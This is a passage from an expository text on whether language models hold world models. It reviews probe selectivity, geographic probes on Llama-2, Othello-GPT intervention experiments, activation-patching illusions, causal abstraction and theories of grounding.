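Ranking representations by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's second layer gave a lower accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but a higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used this. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings gave an accuracy of 96.3%, close to that of either layer, with a selectivity of 20.6.

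*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are rather trivial because they give every word a fixed random tag, whereas in natural language the same word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise, so selectivity is best treated as a warning sign.

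### Geography from word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names, so memorising names would not have helped. But they recognised that a probe could memorise countries. If the activations contained only a separate signal for each country, a linear probe could learn each country's location by giving its signal the right weight. It could fit a map with the countries randomly rearranged as well as the real one, because the geography would be in the probe and its training labels.

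Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time and tested the probe on it. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the share rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the features, and they concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features (such as one for each region) could produce the same result.

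The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their numbers but not their conclusion. He pointed out that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and that researchers had already recovered rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with simpler methods. He also objected that the published map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic.

The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weak evidence against a world model. When the activations are ambiguous, a probe trained to minimise squared error predicts a point between the possible locations, and the midpoint between England and New England is in the ocean. Marcus also cites a complaint by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that the map's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without the two ends meeting. That break comes from the labels Gurnee and Tegmark used to train the probe, so it is weak evidence about the model.

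The argument about word statistics has held up better. Gurnee and Tegmark had set the earlier work aside because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz ran the missing comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's data using *static word vectors*, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name, without processing them through a network, gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. The vocabulary shows roughly how this works. Places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and places farther west have vectors closer to those of American university names.

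Word vectors cannot tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 for latitude, 0.90 for longitude and 0.82 for years of death. The article vectors had an advantage because each was already matched to the right place or person and the names came largely from Wikipedia. They were still much less precise about places, with a median error of about 2,450 km.

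Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why counting words should produce maps at all. They assume that how often two place names or dates appear together depends, apart from how common each is, only on the distance between them:

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ C(distance between i and j)

Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j appear near each other, and C is a function of distance. Word-vector methods compress a large table of such frequencies. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the main components of the compressed vectors are waves along the timeline or across the map, and a linear probe can add up these waves to recover a position. The months of the year repeat, so their vectors form a circle. They found matching shapes in large language models. The circle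 remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of so many other words also varies with the season.

Static word vectors do so well that a high R² alone is not evidence of anything beyond co-occurrence statistics. For this reason, Li and colleagues say that more work would be needed to call the geography in language models *learned* in their sense.

Much of Llama-2's advantage seems to come from sorting places into the right countries. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of that country's places, would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the language models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, though this was still higher than the 0.06 for GloVe, a standard set of word vectors.

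But a probe for the whole world can score well without getting positions within countries right, since differences within countries make up little of the total variation. When Barenholtz removed the country information from Llama-2-7B's activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Removing whatever the word vectors could predict as well lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. This looks like the study's best evidence for geography beyond country labels and simple word vectors, although richer word associations might still explain it. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores of 0.80 to 0.86 for places within the United States cannot come from country labels either, but they could come from state labels, and Barenholtz did not run the baseline on those places.

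Harder tests of generalisation gave mixed results. When a continent was left out of training, every set of activations or vectors did worse than a constant guess. When a long block of years was left out, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 for years of death, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero. The difference is real, but an R² of 0.19 gives only a very rough timeline. The tests also did not go beyond Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, so the results may not hold for current models.

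### Comparing two geometries

Similarity analysis looks for shared structure without training a probe. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used it to test whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. For every pair among 18 common colour terms, they computed how similar the model's activations for the two words were, and how similar the two colours were in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distances reflect how different two colours look. One can compare the two sets of similarities even though activations and colours have no coordinates in common.

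Abdou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which checks whether two tables put each pair of entries in the same order. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs on which the tables agree minus the share on which they disagree, so unrelated tables score about 0 and identical rankings score 1. BERT's best layer reached 0.26, so the tables agreed on about 63% of pairs. (RoBERTa reached 0.33 on words without any context, but scores in that condition varied wildly between layers.) Static word vectors reached 0.23, and simple co-occurrence scores reached 0.11 to 0.17. Abdou and colleagues also trained linear maps from activations to colours, with shuffled colours as the control task. Selectivity was about 0.75 for BERT and 0.72 for the word vectors. As with geography, text alone contains some of the structure, and much of what the language model has is already in word statistics.

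A method that doesn't use a probe avoids the risk of a probe memorising the answer. But it usually weights all the activations equally, so it could miss a map that occupied only a small part of them. Its scores also need a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a network's width and depth distort raw similarity scores, and corrects for this by shuffling how items in the two tables are paired. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer significant.

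### How much a good score is worth

A good probe score on new items shows that the activations contain information about the property in a form that a later layer could read with a single weighted sum. If the score also clearly beats the scores from an untrained network, the raw input and static word vectors, then the trained layers have made that information easier to get. The world map read from Llama-2-7B's activations scores much better than those read from its embeddings or from averaged word vectors. This supports the claim that the model has information about where places are, and that nearby places tend to have related activations. Marcus was answering a version of the paper that used the phrase "literal world models". The later version claims only the "basic ingredients of a world model", which is easier to defend.

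A probe score cannot show that the model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this, and looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. When they fixed one such neuron at different values, Llama-2-7B changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. This is some evidence that the model uses information about dates, but it doesn't show that any later computation relies on distances in time or space.

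Davis suggested a test of whether the model uses the map. The experimenter picks a city that the map misplaces and asks the model how far it is from a city that the map places correctly. If the model uses the map, its answer should be wrong by a corresponding amount. Davis was willing to bet heavily that it would not be. The test is good, provided that the experimenter first checks that the mistake is in the activations and not just in the probe.

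A bad score doesn't prove that the information is absent either, because it may be somewhere else or in another form. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of headlines noticeably better when they added a full stop and probed the activations there instead of at the last word. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curves and surfaces to Llama-2-7B's activations for some of the same names, which could capture structure that a straight line would miss. A researcher who reports that a model lacks some knowledge should therefore say which layers, tokens and kinds of probe they tried.

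## Changing the internal state and checking the output

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it, researchers change the activations partway through a computation, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output changes as the probe's reading predicts. This is called an *intervention*. The best-known example is from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Othello-GPT.

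### Training Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours requires tracking all the flips.

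Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 512 activations per token at each layer. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its only input is the sequence of moves so far. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained the network from random weights to predict the next move in 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Learning the rules would therefore improve its predictions, but learning strategy would not.

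On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked the released network and found 34 illegal moves in 58,992 positions, or about 0.06%. Memorisation could not explain this, because there are far too many possible games. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The new network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, on sequences that could not have been in its training data.

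This rules out a lookup table of games, but the network might still rely on shortcuts that predict legal moves without tracking the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues therefore trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random weights. The error rate of probes with a hidden layer fell to 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with about 26% on the random network.

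### Flipping one disc

Suppose that after some sequence of moves there is a white disc on E6. The intervention changes the activations so that the probe reads a black disc there instead:

1. Run the network on the moves so far and stop after the fourth layer. From the activations x at the last move, the probe reads a board B.
2. Write down the target board B′, which is the same as B except that E6 is black.
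3. Measure the loss L, the mismatch between the probe's reading and B′, and change the activations slightly to reduce it: x ← x − α ∂L/∂x. The constant α sets the size of the step. Repeat this several times, leaving the weights of the probe and the network as they are.
4. Run the next layer. It also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still fit the old board, so it undoes part of the change. Repeat step 3 here and after every later layer.
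5. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on B′.

If B′ has N legal moves, the experimenters take the network's N most probable moves and count as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The baseline is the number of errors against B′ when they leave the activations unchanged.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that can arise in legal play and 1,000 on boards that cannot. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Because the list always has exactly N moves, every illegal move on it takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. The list was therefore exactly right in at least 94% of reachable cases and at least 97% of unreachable ones.

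The unreachable boards rule out one way the network could have succeeded without a board representation. On a reachable board, the edit might have produced an activation pattern that the network had learned to associate with another sequence of moves and the legal moves that follow it. No sequence of moves leads to an unreachable board, so the network could not have learned such an association. It had to combine the states of the squares in a way that never occurred in training.

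The effects were also specific. Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped each square in turn and measured how much the probability of a given move changed. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For another network, which they trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose moves.

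### Mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that this allows, which is that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board state instead of reading it from the model. The probe's high error rate on the random network counts against this, but a simpler probe would provide better evidence.

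In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear representation of the board by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same Othello network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes that used black and white.

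Labelling discs as black or white and labelling them as "mine" or "yours" give the same information if one knows whose turn it is. But a disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. To recover its colour from a network that stores "mine" and "yours", a probe has to reverse its answer after every move, which a probe with a hidden layer can do but a single weighted sum cannot. The nonlinear probes had probably been converting the network's "mine" and "yours" into the colours the researchers had chosen as labels.

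"Mine" and "yours" are also the natural variables for the task. The network predicts moves for both players, and each player must trap the other's discs between their own, so with these variables the same procedure works on every turn. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens) that attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

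A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher asked for the wrong variables. Trying one set of labels after another until something fits has its own danger, since with enough freedom something always will. Here there was an independent reason to prefer the new labels, and the interventions confirmed them. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at every layer:

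x′ = x + αd

where d is the direction and α its strength. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more complicated method. Adding the direction for "empty", which erases a disc, cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

A probe could also get many squares right without tracking flips. *How High Is 0.6?* measures how well facts such as who first played on a square and how long ago predict its state. Any accuracy beyond that has to come from tracking flips. Measured against this baseline, the case for a world model is again strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours".

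The network seems to choose moves using its internal representation of the board alongside other methods. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes read the entire board correctly with the first layer at which the predicted moves were all correct. From about the thirtieth move on, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. By then most empty squares may be legal moves, so simpler rules could be enough. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow such rules. Edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, though, with an average of 0.11 errors.

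### A board that the network does not use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, and about 95% of its predicted moves were legal. A linear probe read the board from this model about as well as from the first layer of the full network, where accuracy was about 91%.

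Hazineh and colleagues took a partial game and two possible next moves. They ran the network on the game with the second move, but changed the activations to match the board that the first move would have produced. If the network used the board, its predictions should have resembled those for the first move. They did in a network with four layers and one head, much as in the full network, but not in the one-layer networks.

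The likely reason is that a one-layer network has no further layers to process the board after its only layer has run. The activations go straight to the final step, which computes a weighted sum for each possible move. A weighted sum isn't enough to check whether a move would trap discs along a line, so the network's representation of the board would be a by-product that it doesn't use to choose moves.

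The same thing can happen in part of a larger network. When Hazineh and colleagues edited single layers of the full eight-layer version, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to either of the last two layers had no visible effect, although probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Probing only those layers would have given an almost perfect score for a copy of the board that was no longer in use. These results are averages over only 50 games. A failed edit can also be the fault of the editing method, but that is less likely here because the same method worked in other layers.

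These layer-by-layer results complicate the previous section's definition of a world model, which splits the network at a single layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the network's successive layers to work on scratch paper, with several layers filling in the board while others already use it. Reading the board may therefore require only one layer, but controlling it can require edits at several.

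### Seven more model families

Othello-GPT is one small model, so it matters whether other architectures learn the same thing. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained models from seven families on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic dataset, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language helped little and often made the models worse at Othello.

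Yuan and Søgaard also fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how similar the two sets were afterwards. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the pair of models and the data. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

It is hard to agree.

 

After training on only 20,000 synthetic games, the models in this comparison still had error rates between 27% and 38%, so whatever their activations had in common was not an accurate model of the game. Models trained on the same sequences could also resemble each other because they had learned the same statistics. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit the activations. Their study shows that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but it adds little to the evidence that a network uses an internal model of the board to do so.

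### From countries to capitals

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games, and experimenters can compute the correct board after every move. It is much harder to say exactly what an edit should do in a model of ordinary language. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, chose a relation with clear answers, that between a country and its capital.

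They gave GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, an example question about the capital of France with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. At each layer, they converted the activations into a prediction as if that layer were the last. In the middle layers the top prediction was "Poland", and at layer 19 it switched to "Warsaw". The switch came when the layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each token separately, added a vector o to the activations:

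x₁₉ = x̃₁₉ + o

Here x̃₁₉ stands for the activations just before the addition.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the same vector would work for other countries. They used nonsense text that repeated a few random words and a country, such as "table mug free China". The model would normally have predicted "China" next, and nothing in the text suggested that capitals were relevant. When they replaced the feed-forward networks' outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Polish example, the top prediction became "Beijing".

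The results were weaker over all the countries. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place in the model's predictions to about third, and it came first in 21.3% of cases. The edit had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between some countries and their capitals, especially countries that rarely appear in text. Sometimes the edit produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. A similar vector for capitalising words worked better, with no effect in only 4% of cases.

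Williams uses this experiment to illustrate how a network could be causally sensitive to a relation between its internal states. If the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is the same as the step from "China" to "Beijing", and the model relies on that step, then the relation affects its answers. He also speculates that the model might work out the step from the French example and apply it to Poland. The experiment shows that adding the vector often promotes the right capital, but not that the model works out the step this way. The right capital already ranked about tenth before the edit, so the vector may instead have favoured capitals in general, while an existing association between China and Beijing favoured Beijing over the others.

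The method also has a narrow range. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect on capitals was weaker. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) reports that vector arithmetic fails for many other relations, such as the one involving national parks. When the answer was already in the prompt, the model hardly needed its later feed-forward networks. These results are evidence that one model uses a reusable step for some facts, but they fall far short of showing that it has a map of the world's countries.

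### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Grant and Han (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common intervention methods often push activations outside their usual range. They call this shift harmless when it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious when it switches on pathways that are normally inactive. They also propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones.

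This worry applies to edits to Othello networks. *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains networks on several variants of the game, adds a vector at all eight layers and warns that this may be more intervention than necessary. The worry is greater for unreachable boards, since no normal input produces them. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) also allows unreachable boards in its tests of Othello variants.

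Still, damage to the activations is an unlikely explanation for Othello-GPT's results. A network in a meaningless state should make more or less arbitrary predictions, but Othello-GPT's list matched the legal moves on the edited board exactly in nearly every case. For an edit to be misleading, it would have to activate a hidden pathway that happened to give the right answer. This is possible, at least in simpler cases.

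### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how an edit can produce exactly the expected output without touching the state that the network normally uses. They study *activation patching*, in which an experimenter runs a network on one input and replaces some of its activations with those from another input. Often the replacement affects only one direction v in the space of activations:

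patched = h + (p′ − p)v

Here h is the original list of activations, and p and p′ measure how far the original and the other activations extend along v.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit contains the number but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output, but its value is always 0. The third carries the number to the output.

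Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and the experimenter patches in activations from the input 5, which are (5, 0, 5). If v points equally along the first two units, the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The third unit, which normally carries the signal, still has the value 1. The output changed because the patch used the information in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

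Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to supply the last word of sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something to the other. If the two are Mary and John, and John is the one giving, the answer is "Mary". The model uses information about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carried this information in the feed-forward part of one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They also searched in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference disappeared:

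| What they patched | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching the whole feed-forward layer slightly helped the model, but patching a single direction within it did a lot of damage. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of that damage. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same check. Experimenters can therefore test for the illusion by removing the part of a direction that cannot influence the output, and by comparing the effect of patching the direction with that of patching the whole component.

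Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that networks spread information over many units, and that there is no reason to expect activations to vary only in directions that affect the output. They also point out that the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their paper that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that halves the model's preference is important even if it seldom changes the answer alone.

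Wu and colleagues also argue that the third unit in the small network, which obviously carries the signal, would fail the check. By their calculation, removing its disconnected part leaves an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But that result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than unit length. At unit length, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. The direction that combines the first two units also gives 5, so the check doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial there, and their case rests on the larger model.

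A dormant pathway is a real feature of a network, as Wu and colleagues say. But whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a pathway that is inactive on every normal input cannot be part of a world model, because the network does not rely on it. The Othello-GPT evidence is fairly safe from this problem because the edits change the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely.

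### Matching any algorithm to any network

The theory of *causal abstraction* formalizes the logic of interventions. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, such as "work out the state of each square, then find the legal moves". An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into these variables and back. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces the value of one variable in the first run with its value from the second, and lets the first run finish. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. An algorithm that passes all such tests counts as a description of what the network does.

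Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any function, then under certain assumptions every network that performs a task meets this standard for every algorithm for that task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, some set of activations at each layer would produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

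The reason is similar to the problem with powerful probes. If the activations still identify the input, an unrestricted map can compute what the algorithm would answer after a swap, then produce activations that make the network give that answer. The algorithm is then implemented in the map rather than in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible nonlinear map, their chosen algorithm matched the models almost perfectly, even when the weights were random and the models could not do the task. This seems to seriously weaken the case for interventions, since a successful edit was supposed to provide evidence that a probe could not.

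Sutter and colleagues themselves give some of the good replies to this objection. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new cases. When they tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, accuracy was low. The accuracy of linear maps also tracked the models' actual ability during training much more closely than the accuracy of more complex maps did. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the information linearly, but they have no general rule for how complex a map may be. Even linear maps can mislead, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

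Othello-GPT is also less open to this objection because its probes were trained only to read the board, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps produce the right outputs. The Othello experimenters did choose a few settings, such as the strength of the edit and the layers to change, but these could hardly encode the rules of Othello. When Nanda and colleagues added a direction they had found by reading the board, the legal moves changed to match. This was a successful prediction about the network, since the map had not been trained to produce that change.

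## Deciding whether the state is about the world or about text

An intervention can show that a network uses an internal state without showing what the state is about. Suppose a language model has a state that links countries to their capitals, and its answers change when researchers edit that state. The state may track which city is the seat of government, or which city names tend to appear near which country names in the training text. Text matches the world closely enough that the model would usually give the same answers either way.

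The suspicion that such states are only about text is strongest for what Williams calls text-bound models, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. These models are like Bender and Koller's octopus, which intercepted messages about coconuts but never came across one. One reply is that the models are indirectly connected to coconuts, because their internal states correlate with the word "coconut" and the word correlates with coconuts. Williams thinks this reply faces a serious obstacle, because people constantly use words for things that are absent, imaginary or long gone.

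In structural theories, a state is about something if it matches that thing and the match helps the system succeed at its task. The first condition seems to avoid the problem, because a map can match a city without being in contact with it. But if a model's only task is to turn text into more text, it isn't obvious why a match with anything other than text should matter.

### Was "Warsaw" the right answer?

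Williams replies that a system's task determines what counts as success, and that its training history determines the task. To show why the task matters, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that nobody retrains the model. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", and so does the model. That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict what people would write next. Nothing inside the model has changed, so we cannot tell from its activations alone whether the answer is right.

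Williams follows Shea in counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or strengthen the behaviour in the past. For a language model, what counts as a success depends on the feedback it received in training.

During pretraining, the feedback depends only on which token comes next, so a falsehood in a training document becomes more probable in the model's output. A base model's task is therefore to produce probable text, and "Warsaw" stays correct until people start writing something else. In post-training with human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the language model. If the raters mark answers down for being false, falsehood is part of the reason the model stops giving them. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully,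 in which case "Warsaw" is a mistake.

We can't tell what a model's internal states are about from the task the whole system performs. A base model continuing an essay by someone who is bad at geography might first work out a country's real capital and then shift to a likely error, using a state about the world to predict text. A model trained to be truthful might rely on associations between names, which are usually good enough. Finding out which structure a model uses takes an experiment.

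### Separating truth from word statistics

Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the facts and the word statistics come apart. He suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, Canberra, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with Abuja. For capitals, the test would go roughly as follows:

1. Find a layer where the relations between the activations for countries and cities roughly match both the real pairs of countries and capitals and the pairs of names that most often occur together.
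2. Edit the activations so that they match the real capitals more closely, and measure how much the model's performance changes.
3. Start again from the original activations, edit them to match the word statistics more closely, and measure the change again.
4. Compare the two. Tightening the correspondence that the model exploits should help more, and loosening it should do more damage.

The measure of performance has to suit the model's training. For a base model, the measure is the probability it assigns to the text that actually comes next, across many contexts, and for a model trained to be truthful, it is how often its answers are true. Williams notes that researchers could reach different conclusions about which correspondence a model exploits, depending on which measure they use.

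The capitals test is a good one, but it can rule out only fairly crude statistics. "Sydney" may well be the city name most often found near "Australia", but the word that usually follows "the capital of Australia is" is surely "Canberra". A model that tracked what follows whole phrases would therefore look as if it tracked the truth. To rule out richer statistics, an experimenter would need facts that most writers get wrong, or facts that changed after people wrote most of the training text, as in the Kraków case.

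### Moving cities on the map

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) report the experiment closest to this test in *More than Correlation*. Like Gurnee and Tegmark, they trained probes to read latitude and longitude from a model's activations, but they also changed the activations to see how this affected the model's answers. Their main test used GPT-Neo, a base model with 1.3 billion weights, and prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". At the twelfth layer, they changed the activations for the last token of the city's name in 80 small steps, moving the probe's reading either towards the city's true location or away from it. The remaining layers then predicted the next word.

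| Edit | Accuracy | Right country among the top five | Average change in the right country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | Rose by 0.18 percentage points | Rose by 0.35 percentage points | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true location | Fell almost to zero | Fell almost to zero | −9.25 |

The score in the last column is the logit, the number the network assigns to a token before converting the scores into probabilities. When a token's logit falls by 9.25, its odds against any token whose logit stays the same fall by a factor of about 10,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the edits towards the true location helped so little because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

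Williams finds two gaps in this evidence. First, Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was true. GPT-Neo had no post-training on human ratings, so on his account they should have measured how well it predicted text. Second, they edited the activations only in relation to real geography. To show that the model exploits the match with geography, they would have had to compare the effects of these edits with those of edits based on word statistics.

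The choice of measure probably makes little difference here, since most text puts cities in the right countries, but the missing comparison matters much more. Barenholtz found that most of what a world-map probe reads from Llama-2-7B could come from knowing each place's country, and this experiment tests that same knowledge. Even if GPT-Neo had only associations between city and country names, moving its activations along the probe's directions might disrupt them and produce the same fall.

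The fall could also be partly due to the edits damaging the network's activations. An edit towards the true location can stop when it gets there, but an edit away from it can continue until the activations are unlike anything the network normally produces. Chen and colleagues used random changes as a control in a related experiment, in which a separate classifier predicted the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and found that they had no effect. They report no such control for next-word prediction, where the sharp fall occurred.

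In the related experiment, Chen and colleagues also made a more informative edit, moving Tokyo's activations towards the location of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. Damage alone would probably not favour South America. But they had trained this classifier themselves, so the result shows that the edit's effect reached the last layer, not that GPT-Neo uses locations to choose words.

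### What human ratings can teach

Philosophers have mostly approached the question through training history. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knows no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend this problem to the lists of numbers inside a neural network, asking whether they can be about things in the world without depending on how people interpret them. They treat this as separate from whether a model understands anything.

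Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on teleosemantic theories to set two conditions for a state to be about the world. The state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries that information. They think text can meet the first condition, because the people who write it live in the world and are affected by it. The causal chain is long, but people also depend on long chains for much of what they know. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they give quarks and ancient cities as examples, though they concede that language models differ substantially from animals in depending entirely on such chains.

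The argument for the second condition relies mainly on post-training. In a simplified example, the raters always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Internal states that help produce true answers then persist because they carry information about the facts. The model may still make things up, but its states have the function of tracking the facts, which matters because it makes it possible for them to be wrong.

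*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from the same kind of theory but argues for a different conclusion. On its account, pretraining gives a model's activations content about co-occurrence statistics, and fine-tuning redirects this content towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings.

The Kraków case helps decide between these views. Suppose the raters have not heard about the move. They prefer "Warsaw" to "Kraków", so training reinforces whatever internal state produces "Warsaw". A frog that swallows a pellet instead of a fly gets no food, whatever anyone believes about the pellet, but a model gets the full reward for a falsehood its raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are mostly true, which is why training on ratings makes models more accurate. But the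 truth affects the reward only through the raters' beliefs, which would have the same effect if they were false.

So the claim that ratings teach a model about human beliefs seems more plausible, at least when raters judge from memory. The difference shrinks if they check each answer against a reliable source. Experimenters could test the two views by adding a third structure to Williams's comparison. They would choose questions on which raters share a misconception, then see whether the model's performance depends more on a match with the facts, the raters' beliefs or the word statistics. The result might well differ by subject.

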